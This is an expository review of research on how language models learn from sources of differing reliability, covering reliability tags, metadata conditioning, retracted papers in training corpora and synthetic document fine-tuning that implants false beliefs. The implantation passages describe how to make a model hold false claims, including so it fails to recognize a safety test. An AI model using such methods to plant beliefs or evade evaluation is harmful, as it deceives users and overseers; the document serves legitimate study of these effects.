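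The main result is that, after stage two, the model more often answered questions about a new alias as if its definition were true when that definition had the reliable tag. This preference did not lower the training loss, because stage two contained no questions. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis, stresses that the loss treated all the statements identically.

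The 2024 paper plots the scores instead of listing them and describes the differences as "small but significant". The preference was consistent over the 20 runs, but the tag only shifted how much the model learned from a definition, rather than making it fully believe or ignore the definition.

The model's loss on the definitions was practically the same for both tags, so it had learned to reproduce "xyz Cleopatra" equally well with either one. The difference appeared only when the model had to use the definition to answer other questions.

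Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked more direct questions, such as "What is the name of xyz?" The model had not trained on such questions and got fewer of them right, but the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger.

The model did better on direct questions about definitions with the new tag, which it had never seen in stage one, than about those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. One possibility is that the model treats statements as true by default, and that stage one taught it to discount the unreliable tag without teaching it to give the reliable one extra trust. But the reliable tag came out ahead when the researchers combined the two stages into one, so the ranking depends on the order of training. The evidence for a difference between the reliable and unreliable tags is much stronger than the evidence that the reliable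 tag increased belief above its normal level.

### How consistent the source has to be

In the main experiment, the tags perfectly predicted whether a definition would fit the answers. Real sources are less consistent, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often the tags were correct. They made a fraction α of the definitions tagged reliable accurate and the same fraction of those tagged unreliable inaccurate, then varied α.

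At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information, and the model ignored them. It still internalized accurate definitions more than inaccurate ones, since it could compare each definition with the answers about the same alias. The tags had more influence as α rose. At α = 0.95, the model internalized the reliable source's occasional inaccurate definitions more than the unreliable source's occasional accurate ones, even though it had trained on answers that showed which definitions were accurate.

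Some deference of this kind is sensible when a source is usually accurate, but it makes the source's mistakes harder to correct. In this experiment, "reliable" means only that a source's definitions agree with the other training text, so a source that repeats a myth will look reliable if the myth is common enough in that text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

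### Where the marker stands

Word order had a strong effect. The model learned to favour the reliable tag on direct questions only when the person's name came last, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" or "xyz qwerty Cleopatra". When the alias came after the name, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz", the model did badly on direct questions regardless of the tag. This fits the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

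When the tag came at the end, as in "xyz Cleopatra qwerty", the preference disappeared on direct questions and was weaker on the ordinary ones. This is probably because Pythia predicts "Cleopatra" before it reaches the tag, so the tag can't affect what it learns from that prediction. English news reports also often put the source at the end ("the drug reduces migraines, the company said"). The experiment used only three-part strings, so it doesn't show that models lose such attributions, but it gives a reason to test them separately from attributions that come first, as in "the company said that the drug reduces migraines".

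Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that the experiment also works when the tag is followed by a full sentence, "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

They also replaced the tags with the ordinary English words "is" and "is not", whose meaning the model should already have learned, and skipped stage one. The model internalized "is" statements better than "is not" statements when tested on direct questions, but not when tested on questions about attributes, such as the person's country. Either the model treated "xyz is not Cleopatra" as a reason to connect xyz with Egypt, or it made little use of either kind of statement when a question required this extra step.

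### Other models and data

Larger Pythia models showed a stronger preference for the reliable tag, which first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Some of this increase is expected because the experiment depends on background knowledge. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition conflicts with an answer about it. The larger GPT-Neo models and Llama 2 7B also showed the effect. The main text counts T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as another replication, but the results in the appendix are less encouraging. T5's accuracy fell during one experiment, and neither effect the researchers were looking for seemed to be present with questions about books and films.

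Pythia did show the preference on books and films, but less strongly on the ordinary questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch on number puzzles, and it showed a weak version of the preference. An image model trained on grids of handwritten digits showed a much larger difference between the tags, as long as it trained on enough aliases. The effect therefore doesn't require a model to have learned about trustworthy sources from human text.

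These are all toy datasets in which a single marker carries all the information about reliability. Web pages have many natural cues to credibility, such as tone and publisher, and some cues, such as retraction notices, may be in a different document from the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that an important next step is to study the kind of data developers actually use.

### Two news sources that disagree

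Each alias in their experiment had only one definition. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting reports about 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot's task differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning data also contained a description without a source, which matched one of the two reports. For the other 20, the model saw only the conflicting reports.

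When the unattributed descriptions always matched TechNews, the model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the remaining chatbots. The figure was 100% when TechNews was right 90% of the time, and 92% when it was right 75% of the time. When the sources were equally reliable, it was 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance. At 75% reliability, the model nearly always chose the better source instead of dividing its answers in proportion to the sources' records. This is the best strategy when it can give only one answer.

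These results look much stronger than those from the tagged definitions, but the test was easier. The model only had to repeat a description, whereas the questions about xyz required it to combine the definition with what it knew about Cleopatra. Berglund and colleagues also ran experiments in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, but the results were inconclusive.

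Models don't always discriminate between sources this way when the prompt names them. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarize two texts while ignoring the unreliable one. When a Reddit text was paired with one from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* or *Encyclopedia Britannica*, it influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. The two studies don't conflict, because keeping a text out of a summary is a different task from choosing between two answers. Together they show that a model can prefer one source without being able to exclude the other.

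### Gradient alignment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two main explanations for implicit meta-learning, and both could be true. The first is about how training on a definition changes the model's answers.

Write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for its loss on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and Q(θ) for its loss on the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". The gradients ∇D and ∇Q give the directions in which each loss rises fastest. Training on the definition moves the parameters a small step η in the opposite direction from ∇D. To a first approximation, the loss on the question then becomes

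Q(θ − η∇D) ≈ Q(θ) − η ∇Q·∇D

If the dot product ∇Q·∇D is positive, the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so learning the definition also makes "Queen" a more likely answer. If it is zero, the model can learn the definition's wording without changing its answer.

The hypothesis is that stage one makes these gradients more similar for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. The same parameter change can help with both the definition and the questions when the definition is accurate, but a change that made the model act on an inaccurate definition would make its answers worse. If the model associates this difference with the tags, the difference will carry over to new definitions in stage two.

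To test this, the researchers calculated the average similarity

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ cos(∇Dᵢ, ∇Qᵢⱼ)

over n definitions with k questions each, where cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. They used the people reserved for stage two, before the model had trained on any of their definitions. The gradients were indeed more similar for definitions with the reliable tag. The dot products gave the same result, but the squared distances between the gradients did not, probably because the gradients for the reliable tag were also longer.

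This measurement is good evidence that a tag changes what the model learns at the moment it trains on the definition. It is weaker evidence about the cause. If learning a definition improves the answers, the gradients must be aligned to some degree, so the measurement partly restates the result. Why stage one produces the alignment still needs to be explained.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that implicit meta-learning comes from a known side effect of stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model on one small batch of examples at a time. Earlier work found that this method tends towards parameters for which different batches have similar gradients, and that the tendency weakens as batches get larger. If the tendency causes implicit meta-learning, larger batches should weaken implicit meta-learning too.

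In a single-stage version of the experiment, the preference for the reliable tag shrank as the batch size grew, and nearly disappeared when each batch contained almost all the data. But the model also did worse on every kind of question, so the preference may have shrunk just because the model was learning less. With Pythia 1B, the trend showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch size, 32.

### Selective retrieval

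The other explanation is that the model retrieves definitions selectively when it answers a question. It may store definitions in slightly different places in its parameters depending on their tags, and learn in stage one to look up the reliable ones and ignore the others. New definitions would then be stored in the same places as earlier ones with the same tag, so the model would use or ignore them accordingly.

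If the model checks the tag before answering, its activations should contain some trace of the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations for questions about xyz to predict which tag its definition had carried. With definitions in the usual order, the probes did no better than chance. They also failed to detect whether an alias had been defined at all. In a July 2024 post about the paper, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov calls the selective retrieval explanation "wrong / incomplete as stated".

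In a modified version of this explanation, the model would look only where it stores reliable definitions and get noise if there is none there for the alias, so it would never need to determine which tag an alias had. The researchers find this plausible but can't explain why the probes would fail to distinguish noise from a real definition.

The probes did succeed when the definitions had the order "xyz qwerty Cleopatra", probably because the model then has to predict the tag from the alias during training, and so learns a link from xyz to its source. It never has to make that prediction when the tag comes first, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

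With the usual order, then, the source's reliability affects how strongly the model holds the claim, but there is no sign that the model can recover the source itself. The model might rightly be more confident about xyz because the claim came from qwerty, but be unable to name qwerty as the source. A more complex probe might still find the tag, so this doesn't prove that the information is gone.

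Models can keep other information about their training in a form that linear probes detect. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of aliases, one after another. Probes distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy. With extra fine-tuning, the model itself could identify an alias's training stage about 80% of the time. Recency is different from reliability, but it matters when a model has trained on both a claim and a later correction.

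Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider a simpler interpretation, in which the model learns that one tag means "this is true" and the other "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a similar account, in which the model infers a source's reliability from what would explain the data. Both accounts describe the behaviour well, but knowing that a tag means "false" would only help a model interpret the sentence it is processing. It doesn't explain why training on that sentence should have less effect on answers elsewhere.

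### Source labels in pretraining

Developers could attach source labels to real pretraining data, a method called metadata conditioning, since most web corpora already record each page's address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document. They trained the model to predict only the text after the name. For the last 10% of training, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them.

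A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens this way, compared with 55.7% for standard training. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues motivate the method with an example about epistemic status, a joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" alongside a biography of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive. But they didn't test whether the trained model treated claims in biographies as more reliable than claims in jokes.

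Replacing each website's name with a random string worked just as well, and short topic labels such as "technology leader biography" worked almost as well (56.6%). Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping similar documents. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful groups, or may just organize what it learns better without judging quality. Only the first would resemble learning whom to trust, so the result with random strings does not by itself show implicit meta-learning, even though Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used random tags.

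The labels also let users steer the model. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when the prompt began with the address of the forum 4chan. The model had clearly learned that text from the two sites differs. But imitating 4chan when given its address is the same behavior Andreas's toy network showed when it wrote in the voice of one type of author, and it doesn't show that the model gives 4chan's claims less weight when no address is present.

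Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared more kinds of label. With full web addresses or detailed quality scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched standard training on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion. Placing a three-level quality score before the text gave no benefit. The scores rate how educational a page is, not whether it is true, so a clear lesson on a discredited theory could score well. Fan and colleagues probed the models for topic, quality and authorship, but not for whether they accepted the documents' claims.

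Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are missing at test time. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings from artificial grammars, with labels showing which rules had produced each string. They then tested the models without labels. Given a five-token prompt, a model trained without labels completed the string grammatically 81% of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, both succeeded about 82% of the time. Probes showed that the models trained with labels were worse at inferring the rules from short prompts.

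If the same holds for natural language, a model trained with explicit source labels might become worse at judging an unlabelled passage from its wording. That would affect users who paste in a sentence or two without saying where it came from. But an artificial grammar is very different from a news report, and none of these studies tested for the effect in real text.

A test of belief would need two labelled sources that make conflicting claims about the same facts, and other text showing which source is usually right. The tester would then ask about new claims without naming either source, as Berglund and colleagues did with GPT-3. The studies by Gao, Fan and Higuchi don't include such a test. Their results concern efficiency, steering and how well models infer hidden structure, so they don't show whether the source records that Bengio and colleagues want in pretraining would make a model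 more careful about what it believes.

Labels placed before a text may also be the wrong choice if the aim is for a model to cite its sources. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier method that puts a document's identifier after the text, so that a model can trace what it learned back to that document. This fits the probe results for "xyz qwerty Cleopatra", where the model had to predict the source from the text before it.

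### Checking sources before training

Source information can also affect what a model learns without appearing in its training text. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) studied systems that keep learning from the news, where a second model judges which claims to admit. They showed four judges false claims about invented people. Each prompt contained one report of a claim, three identical copies from different outlets, or the three copies with a note that they were reprints of one wire story. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each judge accepted.

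| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

The two smaller judges treated copies as confirmation and made no significant use of the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but rejected claims that it would often have accepted from a single report, even though three reprints are no weaker as evidence than one report. The forced choice between true and false explains much of this rejection. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "unsure", it accepted only 11% of the claims from one report and answered "unsure" to every claim that came with the note.

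Removing the copies before the judge saw them worked more consistently than explaining them. In a simulated news stream, showing one report from each group of copies cut acceptance of copied falsehoods by 10 to 24 percentage points, and of true claims by at most 4.2 points on average. These figures measure what the judge accepts. The learner then trains on the accepted claims without the note, so any doubtful ones appear in its training text as bare assertions.

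## Training on false documents that look more or less credible

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used tags that consistently marked reliable claims, but web pages rarely have such tags. Readers judge a page partly by the people and institutions it cites and by how expert it sounds. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether such cues affect what a model learns from false documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of documents making the same false claim, in versions that cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. The model came to treat the claim as true to about the same degree with each version.

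### Implanting a false claim

The experiment used synthetic document fine-tuning, which AI safety researchers use to give models chosen false beliefs, for instance so that a model doesn't recognize a safety test as a test. The method starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. In one description, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. The documents average about 500 tokens, so the usual set of 40,000 contains about 20 million.

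Slocum and colleagues mixed the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text, as in pretraining. They also put a short marker before each synthetic document but didn't train the model to predict the marker. Without the web pages and the marker, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to distantly related questions.

For comparison, they tried two other ways to implant a claim. One was a system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights in one layer to link a subject to a new fact.

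They tested 24 claims, in four grades of plausibility. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's original training data ends.

| Grade | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square | 9 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | 5 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 | 5 |
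| Event after the cutoff | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | 5 |

### Belief depth

A model that repeats a claim when asked may have learned only to repeat it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent true statements.

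The related tasks don't mention the claim. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better. Fine-tuning and prompting both led the model to use most of the false claims, though they worked less well for the egregious ones, and AlphaEdit mostly failed to get the model to use the claims.

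Slocum and colleagues challenged both prompted and fine-tuned models on the false claims. They told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that made the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but fine-tuned models usually maintained it unless it was egregious. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Longer reasoning rarely led models to reject the claim. For example, Qwen3 32B noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F.

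Training tended to work better when the false claim was more plausible to begin with. The probability the original model gave the false answer, relative to the true one, explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The results for events after the cutoff are the least informative, because the true events were surprising and the original model already gave many of the false versions a higher probability.

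### Probes on implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations for 200 true and false statements about ordinary facts. They then tested it on pairs of an implanted false claim and the truth it replaced. They counted a pair as misclassified only if the probe labeled the false claim true and the truth false. The probe misclassified the pairs for most fine-tuned claims, except the most egregious ones. But it also misclassified pairs when the claims were implanted by prompting, even though prompted models abandoned their claims under pressure. Misclassification by this probe is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a claim as firmly as its other knowledge.

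In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the same way in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model. They added 20 topics they hadn't trained the model on, then trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe recognized most of the implanted false claims as false, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. It therefore found no general difference between these claims and real knowledge.

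Even when a probe detects a false claim, the model may not doubt it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves strong traces of that topic in a model's activations. The implanted true claims help control for such traces because they came from the same process. Even so, the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web text does, and the probe relied partly on activation patterns connected with how normal something is. It also relied on patterns connected with hypothetical scenarios, which would be a more interesting sign that the model gave the claims a different status.

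In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) decoded Qwen3-8B's intermediate activations into words as it answered, and measured how strongly words like "false" and "mistaken" came up. These words were prominent when a fine-tuned model dealt with a false claim it hadn't trained on, but not when it dealt with the claim its fine-tuning had implanted. The training therefore seems to have removed an internal sign of falsehood specifically for that claim.

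None of these tests settles whether the model believes the claim in every context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls the work an excellent case study, but warns that the model could still be playing a role or believe the claim only in some contexts.

### Changing who makes the claim

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents affect belief. They began with a poor set that contradicted the original description in places, stated the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised the documents, targeting a different feature each time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly both increased belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

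They then took their best documents and had Claude produce four new versions, with as few other changes as possible.

| Version | Effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | No strong effect |
| Believable invented people and institutions | No strong effect |
| No affiliations or other signs of credibility | No strong effect |
| Everyday language instead of technical terms | Lower on some tests |

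The paper reports that belief did not depend on whether the authorities were real, invented or absent, though it shows the scores only in a chart.

The effect of everyday language is hard to interpret. It was largest on a test in which the model reads a true and a false account and decides which is more likely. Both accounts are highly technical, so a model that had learned the claim in everyday terms may have had trouble recognizing it, even if it trusted experts no more than other sources. Slocum and colleagues also note that rewriting the documents in everyday language changed them more than swapping names did and often made them generic.

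Variety had a clearer effect. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and made them more diverse, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the claim much more in related tasks. Paraphrases of a single description taught the model to state the claim, but it needed many different documents to connect the claim to its other knowledge.

### Why source tags mattered and institutions didn't

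Slocum and colleagues ran this test because the source-tag experiment had suggested that models learn more from sources that look reliable. The two results seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Source tags | Credibility revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of reliability | A random string next to each claim | People and institutions named in the text |
| Earlier training on the source's record | Yes | None in the experiment |
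| A source with a bad record | Yes | No |
| Texts per claim | One short definition | 40,000 documents |
| Model | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3.3 70B |

The model in the tag experiment had learned each tag's track record, and it ignored the tags when that record was uninformative. Llama may have learned from pretraining that some institutions are usually right, but nobody measured whether it had, and the fine-tuning did not reward it for using that knowledge.

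Sutradhar and Roger also showed how much a consistent pattern can change a marker's effect. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with a tagged prompt before each document that contained its claim. They then put new false claims in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt in only 9% of its answers, because when it went along with a claim, it almost always said where the claim came from. The figure was 86% after training on 10,000 claims, as the model had learned to drop an attribution it would otherwise have kept. This result concerns how a model uses its prompt, not how much it learns from a document during training.

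The revisions also never included a source known to be unreliable, such as a hoaxer or a satirical website. An invented institute has no bad reputation, so it resembles the brand-new tag, which did even better than the reliable one on direct questions. Similar results for famous and invented institutions are therefore roughly what one would expect from the tag experiment.

The synthetic documents also agreed with one another and conflicted only with what Llama had learned in pretraining. A source's reputation is most useful when sources conflict, as TechNews and BusinessNews did in Berglund and colleagues' experiment.

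Llama did respond to authority when conflicting evidence was in its prompt. When Slocum and colleagues showed their fine-tuned models the true account, a simulated web search undermined the implanted claims most and a system prompt least. Users had more effect the more confident and authoritative they sounded. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) likewise found that models prefer more credible sources when texts in the prompt disagree. So the failure of famous names to affect training doesn't mean that models can't recognize credibility.

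However, even in prompts, models only weakly distrust unreliable sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that, before post-training, a suggestion from a stranger described as unreliable moved a model's answer about as much as a bare mention of the same option. Post-training taught the model to discount such sources, but only slightly. If models barely learn to distrust a source that the prompt explicitly calls unreliable, subtler signs of unreliability in training documents may well have little effect.

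So much repetition could also have hidden a modest effect of credibility. The model usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. If a document citing a famous institution taught the model 20% more than one without, 40,000 documents without such citations would teach it as much as about 33,000 with them, and both numbers are far above that range. A better test would use just enough documents for the model to begin accepting the claim.

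Repetition can't have hidden every effect, because scores on the side-by-side comparison were still rising at the largest numbers of documents. Switching to everyday language lowered those scores, so a large effect of famous names should also have been visible. Model size doesn't help explain the difference either, because the preference for reliable tags grew with size, which would suggest a stronger effect in Llama than in the much smaller Pythia.

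### What the revisions left unchanged

The revisions changed who made the claim and in what style, but every document still asserted it. No version said that bakers "may" get better results at 450°F, reported the temperature as a rumour or quoted an expert who disagreed. The experiment therefore can't show whether 40,000 hedged documents would leave a model less certain than 40,000 unhedged ones, or what happens when a writer attributes a claim to a source without endorsing it.

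The scoring would make such an effect hard to see in any case, because it measures which version of the claim the model favors and captures little about how firmly the model favors it. For open-ended questions about the claim, the judge decided whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues discarded the ambiguous answers. A reply such as "some bakers recommend 450°F, but I'm not sure they're right" might preserve the status of a doubtful claim very well but could be discarded as ambiguous.

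Fine-tuned models can retain the source of a claim. One set of documents described an invented researcher, Elena Marconi, who had supposedly discovered that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When a user later asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the model recommended them and cited "Dr. Elena Marconi's 2018 research". It used the source to support the claim and did not indicate that the finding might be only one researcher's view.

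### Documents labelled as false

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues changed the documents' stated status by starting each one with a notice that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also summarized the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both versions weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Another notice, which called each document a fake from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

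When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the notices and labeled the contents false. But as with the hedged migraine sentence, a model can learn to predict "450°F" after the notice by strengthening the same link between cakes and that temperature.

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that worked for all the claims. They trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that gave the false account, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

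A simpler explanation is that the prompt contained the false account, so the model could copy the right words with little change to its beliefs. This can be only part of the explanation, because the longer notice also summarized the account and didn't stop the model from believing plausible claims. The format mattered too. The instruction to pretend reduced belief when it came before ordinary documents, but prevented it completely only in conversations, where the model was learning to answer a user who had asked it to play along. Even in conversations, a warning without that instruction reduced belief only in egregious claims.

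## Retracted research in training data

Journals usually announce a retraction in a separate document, published after the article. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, tested warnings placed at the top of each false document. A model has to connect a retraction notice with an article elsewhere in its training data, and the notice may not be in that data.

### Where the marker is

*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommendations from the American standards body NISO, defines a retraction notice as a "distinct publication" that announces the retraction. It also recommends that publishers mark the article itself with "RETRACTED:" before the title, a watermark, a dated running header and a link to the notice.

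Publishers label retracted papers inconsistently. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that more than 20% of the full texts on publishers' websites were not marked as retracted. In computer science, about 82% of official versions are clearly labelled, but *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* warns that copies in university archives may not be. Copies collected for a dataset before the retraction also have no label. Among 884 retractions in clinical research, the median time from publication to retraction was one year, according to *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*.

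### Retracted papers in peS2o

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) counted retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of about 39 million academic papers and abstracts that the Allen Institute for AI prepared for pretraining. Gracia searched the corpus for the titles and years of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The search used only unique titles of at least 30 characters and found 12,651 matches.

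The matching rule failed its first check, scoring 25 out of 30. Gracia kept the rule and measured its precision on 150 new matches, of which 145 were correct. Scaling the 12,651 matches by that rate gives about 12,229 retracted papers, with a 95% interval of 11,694 to 12,470. That is about a third of the papers Gracia searched for, and the share was nearly half in health and biology.

For 115 of the 145 confirmed papers (79%), peS2o contained no mention of the retraction. Claude, an AI model, made these judgements, and no person checked them. Gracia doesn't specify whether the search allowed for titles that begin with "RETRACTED:". If it didn't, it would have missed some labelled papers, and the true share without a mention would be lower than 79%.

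A retraction doesn't always mean that a paper's claims are false. Among the 12,651 matches, the notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11%, and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarized finding may well be true, so a model that preserved the retraction marker would stop relying on the article without necessarily rejecting its claims.

### How the corpus loses the marker

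*peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023) helps to explain why so few retractions are mentioned. Each document in the dataset has six fields, such as its text and date, and none records whether a journal retracted it. The table shows what the processing rules imply for each form of the marker.

| Form of the marker | Likely result in peS2o |
|---|---|
| "RETRACTED:" in the title | Survives if the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, which supplies the titles, had updated its record |
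| Watermark or running header | Probably lost, because the software extracts only section headings and paragraphs |
| Separate notice, as a full text | Usually excluded, because a full text needs an abstract, 500 words and five paragraphs |
| Separate notice, as an abstract | Possible if Semantic Scholar stores the notice's text as an abstract of at least 50 words |
| Citation of the notice | Lost, because the builders removed reference lists |

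The length rule matters because retraction notices are short. The 884 clinical notices had a median length of 109 words, and three-quarters had about 170 words or fewer.

Gracia discovered the missing references while trying to count the papers in peS2o that cite retracted work. The count failed because only 3 of 3,001 papers had a references section. Using OpenAlex, a separate citation index, Gracia found that later works still cited 53% of a random sample of retracted papers at least a year after the retraction. Claude confirmed 24 such citations by reading them. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. These are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that later literature can repeat a retracted claim without mentioning the retraction.

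For most of these papers, peS2o contains no retraction marker for a model to retain. If a model trained only on this corpus repeated their claims with full confidence, the cause would be the data's lack of markers. Real models also train on news, Wikipedia and other web pages, which may report the better-known retractions, so the 79% may overstate the share of retractions that a model never encountered.

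Language models can retain claims from papers that are later retracted. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote questions about claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, the larger corpus that includes peS2o. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers use Dolma, gave answers that exactly matched the papers for 85% to 88% of the questions. The score is high partly because Paul and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered consistently. The journals retracted these papers after the corpus was built, so the result shows that invalidated claims persist in a model's weights, but not that they persist despite retraction notices in the training data.

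### Asking models about famous retractions

Testing whether models retain retractions requires cases that were probably in their training data. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, chose 161 retracted articles that had attracted much attention online. Journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave three open-weight models without web access each article's title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted.

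| Model | Called retracted | Called not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

The models largely agreed on which articles to flag. All three flagged 14 articles in common, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, and none of them flagged 125 others. Thelwall infers that the models had learned something about these retractions from overlapping training data.

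The figures could understate how much the models learned about retractions. Many of the "no" answers gave only one reason, that the supplied text showed no sign of a retraction. In those cases the model seems to have searched the abstract for a notice instead of recalling one. Similarly, the models in Nguyen and Salim's study checked whether a claim was true when the question was about a belief.

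They could also overstate it. When a model correctly labeled an article as retracted, its detailed explanation was usually partly or completely wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to data fabrication, but the journal's notice cites the provenance of the materials, the data processing and doubts about the electrical measurements. A model might produce such an answer because its training text covered a scandal, or because a startling abstract resembles those of papers that journals retract. Either could lead all three models to the same answer, so their agreement doesn't rule out these explanations.

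Thelwall's comparison group isn't enough to settle the question, because most of its articles were presumably far less famous than the retracted ones. The group contained 34,070 articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given the full texts, the models made only 55 false claims of retraction and gave 48,977 correct answers, while nearly 47,000 other replies contained no usable answer. Given only the title and abstract, as in the main test, they made 28 false claims.

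A test with more closely matched papers produced many more false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. The chatbots had apparently learned that Boldt's work was suspect, but not which of his papers had been retracted.

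Models also rarely mention what they have learned about a retraction unless asked. In an earlier study of 217 retracted or questioned articles, including these 161, Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT to rate the quality of each 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*.

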